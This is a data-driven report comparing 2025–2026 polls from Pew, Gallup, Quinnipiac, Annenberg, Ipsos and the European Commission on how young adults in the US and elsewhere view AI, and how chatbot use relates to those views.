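Two other pollsters asked young adults the same question about AI in 2025 and again in 2026, and both found them much more negative the second time. Polls differ on whether young adults are now more negative than older people.

None of these polls uses Pew's concern question. Some ask whether AI does more harm than good, one asks about its effect on the country, and another asks about the pace of development. Their percentages therefore can't be compared directly. It is more useful to compare the shift in opinion and the gap between age groups within each poll.

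### More young adults see harm

The polling company Gallup and Bentley University survey Americans every year about business and society. In the latest survey, 3,270 members of Gallup's panel answered online between May 4 and May 11, 2026. Like Pew, Gallup recruits its panel at random. In one question, respondents chose whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both.

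Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of young adults said AI does "more harm than good". The share was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. All age groups became more negative in the last year, but young adults had the largest increase, at 11 points. A separate survey of Gen Z by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation also found that Gen Z adults had become more negative about AI.

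The latest rise is probably too large to be due to chance. If only one in ten respondents was under 30, half the group's share of the population, and weighting widened the margin of error by a fifth, the margin for young adults would be about 6.5 points. The margin for a change between two such surveys would be about 9 points, less than the 11-point rise.

Young adults also became less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2025, 30% of them had at least some trust, about the same as the 31% of all adults. A year later, 20% of young adults had at least some trust, compared with 27% of all adults. The share of young adults with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. This question measures opinion of companies as well as of AI, so it is weaker evidence of a turn against the technology.

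Quinnipiac University in Connecticut has interviewers call randomly generated telephone numbers instead of using a panel, so panel conditioning can't explain its results.

Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer. It interviewed 1,562 adults from April 3 to April 7, 2025, and 1,397 from March 19 to March 23, 2026. Its 2026 Gen Z group was adults born in 1997 or later, which matches Pew's young adults almost exactly. Each pair in the table gives the percentage expecting more harm, then the percentage expecting more good. The figures come from two Quinnipiac University Poll releases, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026).

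| Generation | Approximate age in 2026 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gen Z | 18–29 | 42 / 47 | 55 / 36 |
| Millennials | 29–45 | 40 / 44 | 52 / 40 |
| Gen X | 45–61 | 42 / 40 | 57 / 33 |
| Baby Boomers | 61–80 | 51 / 30 | 58 / 33 |
| All adults | 18 and over | 44 / 38 | 55 / 34 |

In 2025, more Gen Z adults expected good than harm from AI. A year later, the share expecting harm had risen by 13 points. If Gen Z made up a fifth of the respondents both times, the margin of error for that change is about 10 points.

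The share expecting harm also rose among older generations, by 12 points among Millennials and 15 among Gen X. Among Gen Z, the increase came mostly from people who had expected more good, whose share fell by 11 points. But among all adults, it came mostly from people who had previously offered no opinion, whose share fell from 18% to 11%. Among Baby Boomers, the shares expecting harm and good both rose.

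### Two results that seem to point the other way

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a randomly recruited online panel what impact AI would have on the US over the next 10 years. The answers ran from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equal" in the middle. It put the question to 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and to 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives these percentages for people who expected a somewhat or very negative impact:

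| Age | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 53% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 42% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 30% |
| All adults | 42% | 39% |

The 6-point fall among young adults is weak evidence that they became less negative. Only 222 of them answered the first survey and 213 the second, so each figure has a margin of error of nearly 9 points. Most respondents took part in both, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable, but hardly enough to establish a 6-point fall. The surveys were also only about four months apart, so they can't show whether opinion changed over a year or more.

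The second result comes from Generation Lab, a firm that surveys young people. It polled 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 for the news site Axios between July 29 and August 4, 2026. Axios' *Youth poll* reports that 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier.

The 71% figure is compatible with growing unease, because it combines people who became more comfortable with people whose comfort didn't change. If 11% had become more comfortable, 60% had not changed and 29% had become less comfortable, young people would be less comfortable on balance. The 71% would also include someone who disliked AI just as much in 2026 as in 2025. And people can grow used to a chatbot while worrying more about where the technology is heading.

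The poll's stated margin of error of 3.01 points is almost exactly what a simple random sample of that size would give. It allows for almost no loss of precision from weighting, so the real margin is probably wider.

Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, told Axios that the respondents were "thumbs-down on everything", including the president, the economy and both political parties. In the same poll, 48% rated the economy as poor. Some of young people's pessimism about AI may therefore be part of a broader discontent. Measuring how much would require tracking both over time, which a single poll can't do.

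Gallup and Quinnipiac thus support Pew's finding that young adults became more negative about AI. The Annenberg and Generation Lab results are consistent with it but can't confirm it.

### Why did the national trends differ?

Gallup's and Pew's results match much more closely for young adults than for the country as a whole. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of young adults who answered negatively about AI fell by 3 points in both series. It then rose by 9 and 11 points in Gallup's next two surveys, and by 8 points in each of Pew's next two.

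Nationally, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Pew's concerned share barely changed, and its middle category also held steady at 36% to 38% (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The estimates for people aged 30 and over in this table assume that young adults are a fifth of the adult population.

| Group and question | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
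| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young adults, more harm than good (Gallup) | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| Aged 30 and over, more harm than good (estimate) | 43% | 30% | 37% |
| Young adults, more concerned than excited (Pew) | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 30 and over, more concerned than excited (estimate) | 55% | 51% | 51% |

In 2023, young adults were about 13 points less negative than people aged 30 and over in both Gallup's and Pew's series. By 2026, they were more negative, by about 10 points in Gallup's series and 4 in Pew's. The two national trends differ because of the older group. Its negative share fell by about 13 points in Gallup's series between 2023 and 2025 and then rose by about half that amount, while in Pew's it fell by about 4 points and stayed there.

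The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Roser, who compared five surveys, stresses that small changes in a question or its answer options can shift results substantially. All five surveys found more negative than positive views, but the positive share ranged from 9% in the Pew and Gallup surveys to 34% in Quinnipiac's. It was 18% in Annenberg's June–July survey, which used a five-point scale.

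Gallup asks people to judge what AI does, while Pew asks how its increased use in daily life makes them feel. An accountant might have believed in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. By 2025, she finds a chatbot helpful for drafting letters and thinks AI does equal amounts of harm and good, but she may still be more concerned than excited about its spread. Her answer to Gallup would then have moved from negative to the middle, while her answer to Pew stayed the same. If bad news later convinced her again that AI did more harm than good, her Gallup answer would move back, and her Pew answer would still not change.

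Quinnipiac's results fit this explanation. Quinnipiac also asks about harm and good, and the national share expecting more harm rose by 11 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Gallup's share rose by 8 points in about the same period, while Pew's concerned share rose by 2. Judgments of harm may have changed more that year than the balance between concern and excitement.

But wording doesn't explain everything. Young adults use AI more than older people do, so if useful experience with chatbots had made people less likely to see harm, young adults' views should have improved the most. Instead, they became more negative between 2023 and 2025, while everyone else became less negative. Useful experience could explain the change among many people over 30, but something else must have been happening among the young.

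Gallup and Pew also use different panels, whose members may differ in ways that weighting doesn't correct. Chance is unlikely to explain a 9-point national fall in samples of thousands. A pollster could separate the effect of wording from the other differences by asking the same people both questions, in random order, and repeating this for several years.

Expectations of harm from AI seem to have risen by spring 2026 and then leveled off. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 53% of adults expected more harm than good, compared with 55% in March. Annenberg's national figure also barely changed between its two surveys.

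The polls disagree most about people in late middle age. Pew found that concern fell among people aged 50 to 64. But between 2025 and 2026, Gallup found that all age groups became more negative, and Quinnipiac found that expectations of harm rose most among Gen X, who were about 45 to 61. Different wording may also explain this disagreement, but neither of the other polls supports Pew's finding for this age group.

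### Are young adults now more negative than older people?

The next table compares young adults with everyone else in each poll that published enough detail. The figures for people aged 30 and over are again estimates.

| Poll | Negative answer | Young adults | Aged 30 and over | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Negative impact on the US | 53% | 39% | 14 points |
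| Gallup, May 2026 | More harm than good | 47% | 37% | 10 points |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Negative impact on the US | 47% | 38% | 9 points |
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 55% | 51% | 4 points |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | More harm in day-to-day life | 55% | 55% | None |

Gallup's gap and the first Annenberg gap are probably too large to be due to chance. The second Annenberg gap is about as large as its margin of error, and it doesn't independently confirm the first, because 1,241 of the 1,320 respondents had also taken part in the earlier survey. Pew's gap is within its margin of error.

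In the Annenberg data from June and July, young adults were 17 points more likely than people aged 65 and over to expect AI to have a negative impact on the US, with a margin of error of about 11 points. They were also about twice as likely to expect a very negative impact (30% against 14%). In Pew's survey, the oldest group was more likely than the young to be concerned.

The Annenberg center asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas, from medical research to household utility costs. Young adults were more likely than adults in general to expect a negative effect in all 13, although in some the difference was only 2 or 3 points.

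Quinnipiac found no such gap even when it asked about concern directly. In March 2026, 78% of Gen Z adults and 80% of all adults were somewhat or very concerned about AI. In both groups, 35% were excited about it. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, and because the shares for all adults add up to 115%, at least 15% of adults must have been both concerned and excited.

The polls may disagree because Gallup and Annenberg asked about AI's effect on society or the country, whereas Pew and Quinnipiac asked about daily life. Young adults might be more pessimistic than older adults about AI's effect on the country but not about its effect on their own lives. In Pew's February 2026 survey, however, young adults were more negative than people aged 50 to 64 about AI's effect on them personally as well as on society.

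Age differences also appear in answers about the pace of AI development. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The center interviewed 2,140 members of a randomly recruited panel from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 and over. They did not give the percentages, so the size of the gap and the views of people aged 30 to 59 are unclear.

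A poll for *The Economist* points in the opposite direction. Between May 29 and June 1, 2026, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults (YouGov, 2026). Even so, majorities in every age group thought it was moving too quickly. Grouping all adults under 45 together may hide a difference between people in their twenties and those in their thirties and early forties. In another YouGov poll that month, CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses from AI.

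YouGov's panel is opt-in, so these two polls are weaker evidence than polls that recruit people at random. They are still a reason not to treat the age gap as settled.

Party affiliation can explain only a small part of the gap. Young people lean Democratic, and 76% of Democrats told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The parties were closer on Annenberg's question in June and July, when 41% of Democrats, 36% of Republicans and 46% of independents expected AI to have a negative impact on the US. Generation Lab's respondents were 37% Democrats, 26% Republicans and 29% independents. If young adults had that mix and answered like others of the same affiliation, about 41% of them would have expected a negative impact, only 2 points above the national figure, but 47% did.

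## Are young people in other countries as concerned?

In the first half of 2025, young Americans were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI than young people in any of the 24 other countries where Pew asked about this. In most of those countries, people under 35 were far less concerned than people aged 50 and over. In the United States the gap was only 7 points, even before the latest rise in concern among young Americans.

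### Pew's survey of 25 countries

Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and compared their answers with those of 5,023 Americans surveyed in June 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) put the concerned share at 50% in both the United States and Italy, the highest of the 25 countries. Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%) were too close behind to rank with confidence. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%, and the median was 34%.

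In 15 countries, the most common answer was "equally concerned and excited". Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

Some of the low figures partly reflect missing answers. India had the second-lowest concerned share, at 19%, but about a quarter of Indians gave no answer. Among those who answered, the share was about 26%. In South Korea, almost everyone answered, and 61% chose the middle option.

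The age chart in the same report lists 19 countries where people aged 50 and over were significantly more concerned than people under 35. The European averages in this table weight each country equally.

| Region or country | Concerned share, 18–34 | Concerned share, 50 and over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 47% | 54% |
| Canada | 36% | 51% |
| Europe (10 countries) | 18% to 34%, average 25% | 35% to 59%, average 45% |
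| Argentina, Brazil and Mexico | 25% to 32% | 43% to 60% |
| Australia | 42% | 57% |
| Japan | 14% | 38% |
| Israel | 14% | 29% |
| South Africa | 26% | 35% |

The age gap was widest in Greece, where 18% of people under 35 and 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, and narrowest in the United States. In the other six countries (India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey), older people were not significantly more likely than younger people to be mainly concerned, and no more than 32% of people overall were.

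Older Americans ranked fifth among the 19 countries in the share who were concerned, behind older Brazilians, Greeks, Italians and Australians. But Americans under 35 ranked first, at almost twice their age group's median of 25%. They make up about 29% of US adults. If they had matched the median, the national figure would have been about 44%, and the United States would have ranked sixth, just behind Canada.

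The 5-point lead over young Australians may be due to chance. Pew interviewed about 1,200 people per country on average. If 300 of them were under 35, the margin of error for that group would be roughly 7 points. The 11-point lead over young Canadians is probably too large to be due to chance.

Part of the American lead may also come from how Pew collected the answers. Most Americans answered online, and Pew used a largely online panel in Australia too. In the other 23 countries, interviewers spoke to people by phone or in person, and some people may admit less worry to an interviewer. The two countries with online panels also had the two highest concerned shares among people under 35, which suggests that the method may matter. But to explain this pattern, the method would have to affect young people much more than older people, because older Greeks, Italians and Brazilians were at least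 as likely to tell interviewers they were concerned as older Americans and Australians were to say so online.

### Nervous and excited at the same time

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a newer survey of 32 countries, measures separately whether products and services that use AI make people nervous and whether they make them excited. It reports more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

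In the Ipsos (2026) survey, people under 35 were the age group most likely to be excited about AI, at 56% on average, and also the most likely to be nervous about it, at 52%. At least 8% of them must therefore have felt both, and probably many more did, since some people feel neither.

This helps explain how young people can be the most nervous age group in Ipsos' survey and the least concerned in Pew's. Ipsos counts people who feel both nervous and excited in each of its percentages, but most of them probably fall outside Pew's concerned share.

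The regional results are harder to reconcile. Pew found Brazil to be one of the most concerned countries, although Ipsos describes Latin America as relatively excited. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford University's AI research institute (HAI), counts Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI, but in Pew's survey 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited and 32% mainly concerned.

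Differences in sampling may explain much of this. Ipsos mostly surveys people online, which in poorer countries leaves out many people who are older, rural or less educated. Pew interviewed people in person in Brazil and Indonesia. In Brazil, 60% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of people under 35, so a sample with too few older people would considerably understate the country's concern.

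### Is Europe "the same" picture?

The technology news site The Next Web covered Pew's August 2026 release in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) and described the picture in Europe as the same. It cited a European Commission survey of 18 member states, in which fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people.

The European Commission added questions about AI to the regular consumer surveys that EU member states carry out. The survey took place in March 2026, according to *AI Use Grows in Cyprus, 57% of Consumers on Board*, an article from the Cypriot news outlet Politis. It included 18 countries, but not France or Italy. The Commission first wrote about the subject in April, in *European Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), and returned to it in May in a special chapter of its *Spring 2026 Economic Forecast* (2026).

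The Next Web describes the ranking correctly. But the Commission's percentages, which the article leaves out, show that most young respondents were not afraid:

| Group | Very afraid of losing work to AI | Somewhat afraid | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18–29 | 17% | 30% | 47% |
| Aged 50–64 | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| Lowest-income quarter | 23% | 36% | 59% |
| Highest-income quarter | 9% | 22% | 31% |
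| Secondary education or less | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| Higher education | 9% | 25% | 34% |

Income made more difference than age. Young people tend to earn less, so income may explain some of the 15-point age gap, but the published figures don't separate the effects of age and income. Answers also differed by country. Politis reports that 89% of respondents in Cyprus were not afraid of losing their job to AI, compared with 60% across the EU.

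The Commission's figures on fear also cover only people who already use AI for work-related tasks, so they exclude anyone who avoids AI because they distrust it. Pew's concerned share would include those people.

Even with identical samples, the two questions would measure different things. The Commission asks about one possible harm to the respondent, while Pew asks respondents to weigh their excitement against their concern overall. Suppose a student in Lisbon saves hours a week with a chatbot and expects AI to cure diseases, but fears it will keep her from being hired as a junior lawyer. She would count as afraid in the Commission's survey but could truthfully tell Pew that she is more excited than concerned. A retired teacher in Athens who detests AI-written news but has no job to lose would count as mainly concerned in Pew's survey and unafraid in the Commission's, if it included him.

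The two surveys show opposite age patterns. In all seven countries that took part in both (Germany, Greece, Hungary, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden), Pew found people aged 50 and over more concerned than people under 35, by 12 to 41 points. Across its 18 countries, the Commission found young people more afraid. Both findings can be true, since a 25-year-old has about 40 years of work ahead and a 60-year-old only a few.

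In another European survey, described by CESSDA, a consortium of European social science archives, roughly 40% of respondents thought AI put their job at risk, though younger people were somewhat more optimistic than others about technological change. According to *AI Monthly* (2026), from the Dutch bank ING, younger and more educated people in the eurozone use AI the most and are the most anxious about their jobs. This matches the Commission's findings on age but not on education.

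The Next Web may still be right about 2026. Pew's European figures date from early 2025, and the share of young Americans who are concerned rose 8 points after June 2025. Young Europeans may have become more concerned too, but a survey about losing work can't show whether they did.

### What the comparison suggests about causes

Widespread use of AI doesn't by itself make young people mainly concerned. In 2025, 64% of EU residents aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text or images) in the previous three months, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). In the nine EU countries Pew surveyed that year, between 18% and 34% of people under 35 were mainly concerned. Young Americans also use chatbots widely, but 47% of them were mainly concerned. If use contributes to their concern,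 it must do so together with something weaker or absent in Europe.

In the Commission's survey, 46% of people aged 18 to 29 who used AI for work-related tasks said it made them much faster, compared with 31% of those aged 50 to 64. The younger group was also more afraid of losing work. Both could have the same cause, since a person who has watched a chatbot finish an afternoon's work in a minute has good reason to find it useful and to wonder whether people will still be paid to do that work.

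Hearing more about AI doesn't explain the American figure either. In Pew's survey, 60% of Americans under 35 had heard or read a lot about AI. The share was higher in Japan (77%), France (73%) and Germany (72%), but far fewer young people in those countries were mainly concerned. Across the 18 countries with published figures for both, the share of people under 35 who had heard or read a lot about AI has a weak negative correlation with the share who were mainly concerned (about −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1).

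Young people's concern may depend more on what they hear about AI than on how much they hear. The United States, Australia and Canada had the three largest shares of people under 35 who were concerned, and the United Kingdom had the sixth largest. News and social media posts in English circulate easily among these four countries, so shared coverage could be part of the reason. However, Pew did not ask what people had heard about AI or where they had heard it. The use of online panels in the United States and Australia may also account for some of the pattern.

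Concern has a clearer connection with whether people trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, which Pew also asked about. Among all adults in the 25 countries, the correlation between that trust and the concerned share is about −0.5, so concern tends to be higher where trust is lower. Poushter and colleagues found the same tendency within 19 of the countries. In Greece, for example, 51% of mainly excited people trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 16% of mainly concerned people.

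But trust is a poor explanation for concern among young people in particular. Greece had the lowest trust, at 22%, and one of the least concerned young populations. American trust, at 44%, was between that of Japan (41%) and France (47%), but only 14% of people under 35 in Japan and 25% in France were mainly concerned. Australians were more trusting than most, at 65%, yet young Australians were second only to young Americans in concern. It is also unclear whether distrust leads to concern or concern to distrust, because people who like AI may see less for a regulator to get wrong. Pew asked Americans the two questions in separate surveys, so its report doesn't show whether distrustful Americans were more concerned.

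The job market for young people is weak in the euro area too. The European Central Bank (2026) reports that employment growth among young workers there was relatively strong until mid-2023, then slowed sharply and has recently turned negative. The slowdown began well before Pew's interviews in early 2025, when young people in the euro area were still far less concerned about AI than young Americans. This suggests that a poor job market isn't enough on its own to cause the concern, but the evidence is weak because some of the deterioration came after the interviews.

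The timing of the American change may be a better clue. Ipsos reports that attitudes worldwide shifted suddenly once, between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and have changed little since. The share of Americans who were concerned jumped in every age group at about the same time, so that part of the increase was not specifically American. Among young Americans, the share has risen another 13 points since 2023, and Ipsos' global results show no similar rise. But an average across 32 countries and all ages can hide a change among young people, as Pew's flat national average did in the United States.

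## How does using AI relate to young adults' opinion of it?

Young adults are among the heaviest users of AI chatbots in the United States, and they are also the age group most likely to expect harm from AI. Using chatbots does not seem to have caused this pessimism, because the most frequent users among them are the most positive about AI, and young people's feelings about it worsened in a year when their use hardly changed.

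### Use and expectations by age

From February 17 to 23, 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults whether they used chatbots and what impact they expected AI to have over the next 20 years. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in this table. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage who expected a negative impact, then the percentage who expected a positive one.

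| Age | Ever use chatbots | Use them daily | Impact on society | Impact on themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48 / 14 | 37 / 20 |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39 / 17 | 30 / 26 |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38 / 18 | 28 / 24 |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 35 / 15 | 28 / 17 |
| All adults | 49% | 24% | 40 / 16 | 31 / 23 |

Nearly everyone else expected equal amounts of good and bad or wasn't sure.

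People aged 30 to 49 are the most useful comparison because they use chatbots about as much as young adults do. Yet the share who expected AI to be bad for society was 9 percentage points lower among them. The margin of error for that difference is about 5 points, judging by Pew's other surveys of this size. They were also almost evenly split on whether AI would harm or benefit their own lives, while nearly twice as many young adults expected harm as benefit. If heavy use were enough to make people pessimistic, the two groups should have similar opinions.

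The comparison with the oldest group is less clear, because many older people weren't sure what to expect. Among people aged 65 and over, 21% weren't sure about AI's impact on society and 29% weren't sure about its impact on themselves, compared with 8% and 12% of young adults. Excluding those who weren't sure, 52% of young adults and 44% of the oldest group expected a negative impact on society. The figures for the impact on themselves were closer, at 42% and 39%.

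### What young adults use chatbots for

Young adults and people aged 30 to 49 also use chatbots for much the same things. The percentages below are shares of everyone in each age group, including people who never use a chatbot. The figures for work are the exception, as they cover only people with jobs.

| Use | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
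| Tasks at work | 41% | 43% | 29% | 18% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 34% | 34% | 18% | 5% |
| Fun or entertainment | 33% | 36% | 20% | 7% |
| Diet and fitness information | 30% | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| Medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| News | 15% | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Young chatbot users differ most clearly from older users in turning to chatbots for emotional support. About 30% have done so, compared with about 21% of users aged 30 to 49. Young adults are also the most confident in their ability to use chatbots, with 31% of the age group extremely or very confident.

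Pew asked users whether chatbots help or hurt them in five ways, and found a clear difference between age groups only for creativity. Among all young adults, 25% said chatbots help their creativity and 20% said they hurt it. In older groups, clearly more people said chatbots help than said they hurt. The last column shows the figures recalculated for chatbot users only.

| Age | Helps / hurts creativity, everyone | Helps / hurts creativity, users only |
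| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 25 / 20 | 38 / 30 |
| 30–49 | 27 / 14 | 44 / 23 |
| 50–64 | 20 / 7 | 48 / 17 |
| 65 and over | 10 / 2 | 43 / 9 |

Young users were somewhat less likely than older ones to report a benefit and more likely to report harm, and the gap was much wider for harm. This may be because many of them are still learning to write, draw or design. A student who lets a chatbot outline every essay may lose practice she needs, while a 60-year-old who asks one for a birthday verse probably doesn't need the practice.

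On the other four questions, views differed less by age. According to the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 61% of chatbot users of all ages said chatbots help their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Most users saw no effect on their happiness or their relationships.

### Why the figures don't show that use breeds doubt

Among young adults, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, but Pew's percentages by age don't show how much these groups overlap. If all the non-users, 34% of the age group, expected harm, the remaining 14% would be users, or about one user in five. If none of the non-users expected harm, the full 48% would be users, or nearly three users in four. Any share between these is also possible.

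Some groups that are at least as likely as young adults to use chatbots are much more optimistic about AI. Upper-income adults use chatbots at the same rate as young adults, 66%, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 34% of them expected AI to be good for them personally and 24% expected it to be bad. Asian adults use chatbots slightly more, at 70%, and were twice as likely to expect a personal benefit as harm. Women are now almost as likely as men to use chatbots, after trailing by 11 points in 2024, but they were about twice as likely to expect harm to themselves as benefit, while men were about evenly split.

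Changes over time don't suggest that use causes concern either. Pew's August 2024 survey asked about both chatbot use and concern, so the changes since then have the same starting point:

| Age | Chatbot use, August 2024 to February 2026 | Concerned share, August 2024 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +11 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +20 points | +4 points |
| 50–64 | +17 points | −9 points |
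| 65 and over | +11 points | No change |

Use grew most among people aged 30 to 64, whose concern rose slightly or fell. The 2024 figures count anyone who had "ever used" a chatbot, including people who had tried one and stopped, so current use probably grew more than the table shows. These figures are averages for whole age groups, so they don't show whether the people who use chatbots are the same people who are concerned about AI. Answering that would require survey results that report use and concern for the same people.

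### Frequent users in Gen Z are the most positive

Gallup did this in a survey of Gen Z for the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. It questioned 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 online between February 24 and March 4, 2026, reaching 695 of them, aged 14 to 18, through adults on its panel. The margin of error for the whole sample is 3.6 points. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) gives the percentages who agreed that AI made them feel each of five emotions:

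| AI makes me feel | Daily users, 2026 | People who never use AI, 2026 | All of Gen Z, 2026 | All of Gen Z, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curious | 69% | 28% | 49% | Not asked |
| Excited | 44% | 4% | 22% | 36% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% | 18% | 27% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% | 42% | About the same |
| Angry | 18% | 59% | 31% | 22% |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Roughly 350 respondents used AI daily and 300 never did, so the 32-point difference in anxiety between the two groups has a margin of error of about 11 points.

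Although young people who use AI are less likely to be anxious about it than non-users, most anxious young people do use it. Non-users made up only 19% of Gen Z, and they accounted for about 11 percentage points of the 42% who were anxious. The rest, nearly three quarters of the anxious group, used AI at least occasionally.

Adults in general show a similar pattern. In November 2025, the research organization NORC asked 1,090 adults whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 66% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives expected it to make society better and 31% expected worse. Among people who never used it, 19% said better and 65% said worse. Among occasional users, 63% said worse, so occasional use doesn't seem to go with a much better opinion of AI.

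### A year of falling enthusiasm

The shift in young people's feelings about AI in Gallup's surveys is harder to explain than the gap between users and non-users. Excitement fell by 14 points from 2025 to 2026, hope fell by 9 and anger rose by 9, but how often young people used AI did not change significantly. About half used it at least weekly in both years. The 2025 survey covered a slightly different age range, 13 to 28 according to Gallup's *How American Youth View AI*, but that is unlikely to account for changes this large.

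Because young adults' use of AI was stable, a shift toward heavier or lighter use can't explain why they became less excited about it. Excitement fell by 14 points overall and by 18 points among daily users, so it must have fallen by about 13 points on average among everyone else. Hope fell by 11 points among daily users.

Gallup concludes that negative sentiment is rising "even among frequent users", but daily users became less enthusiastic without a significant change in their anger or anxiety. If their anger stayed level, the overall 9-point rise in anger would require a rise of nearly 12 points among people who used AI less often or not at all. A drop in enthusiasm is still enough to raise the share Pew counts as concerned, even if nobody becomes more worried.

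### Does liking AI lead to use, or use to liking?

People who like AI are probably more willing to use it. If so, users would be more positive than non-users even if using AI had never changed anyone's mind.

Non-users' reasons for not using chatbots suggest that people often form an opinion of AI before they use it. In Pew's February survey, 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% were concerned about how their personal information would be used and 45% didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. Only 29% gave not knowing how to use them as a major reason. These answers come from non-users of all ages, however, and most of them were older than 30.

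The reverse could also be true, with AI use reassuring people who started out wary. Surveys that question people only once can't show which of these explanations is right. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which uses Pew data to relate AI use to opinion, makes this point about its own analysis. Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says* (2025), which reports on a survey of young people, gives the same warning.

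Experiments can test whether using AI changes people's opinion of it, because the researchers decide at random who uses it. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments about AI* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience with chatbots. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, and others didn't. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and of some familiar uses of AI, such as in medicine. It didn't change how hopeful they were about AI's potential for society.

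Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, found a somewhat broader effect among 1,041 working-age British adults. Those who used generative AI in the experiment ended up with more positive attitudes toward it than the others, and felt no more at risk from it. The researchers ran the experiment in mid-2023, when such tools were new and few workplaces relied on them. They expect that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*.

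Using AI can also reassure some people about it. A trade-press article, *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI*, describes a study that surveyed people before and after ChatGPT's release. People who had tried ChatGPT were more likely to move from having no view about AI in healthcare to seeing benefits, though overall opinion became slightly more cautious.

The gap between users and non-users therefore probably exists mostly because people who already view AI favorably are more likely to use it, and partly because using it reassures them. But a single conversation in 2023 is a poor guide to the effect of three years of regular use. Neither explanation accounts for the loss of enthusiasm after 2025, when daily users became less excited despite having plenty of experience that should have reassured them.

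People's opinions of AI may depend more on what they learn from others than on their own experience. Margalit and Raviv tested both influences in an experiment with over 1,500 American workers, published in the *British Journal of Political Science*. Either a person or an algorithm assigned each worker a paid task, and some of the tasks involved reading favorable or unfavorable material about AI. Having an algorithm as a boss affected how well people worked but not their views on using AI for public decisions. Reading about AI changed those views, even when the material contradicted what people already thought. Taking orders from an algorithm is different from chatting with one, but the result suggests how opinion could worsen among users and non-users at the same time.

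### Using AI without liking it

Some young people may use AI because they feel they have to. A junior analyst whose manager expects her to use a chatbot for every report would count as a daily user, whatever she thought of it. If more daily users now felt obliged to use AI, their excitement could fall even if their use did not.

Gallup found that 52% of Gen Z students expected to need AI in college or other further education, up from 47% a year earlier. Among chatbot users of all ages, the Pew Research Center found that 36% enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, while 25% enjoyed it not too much or not at all.

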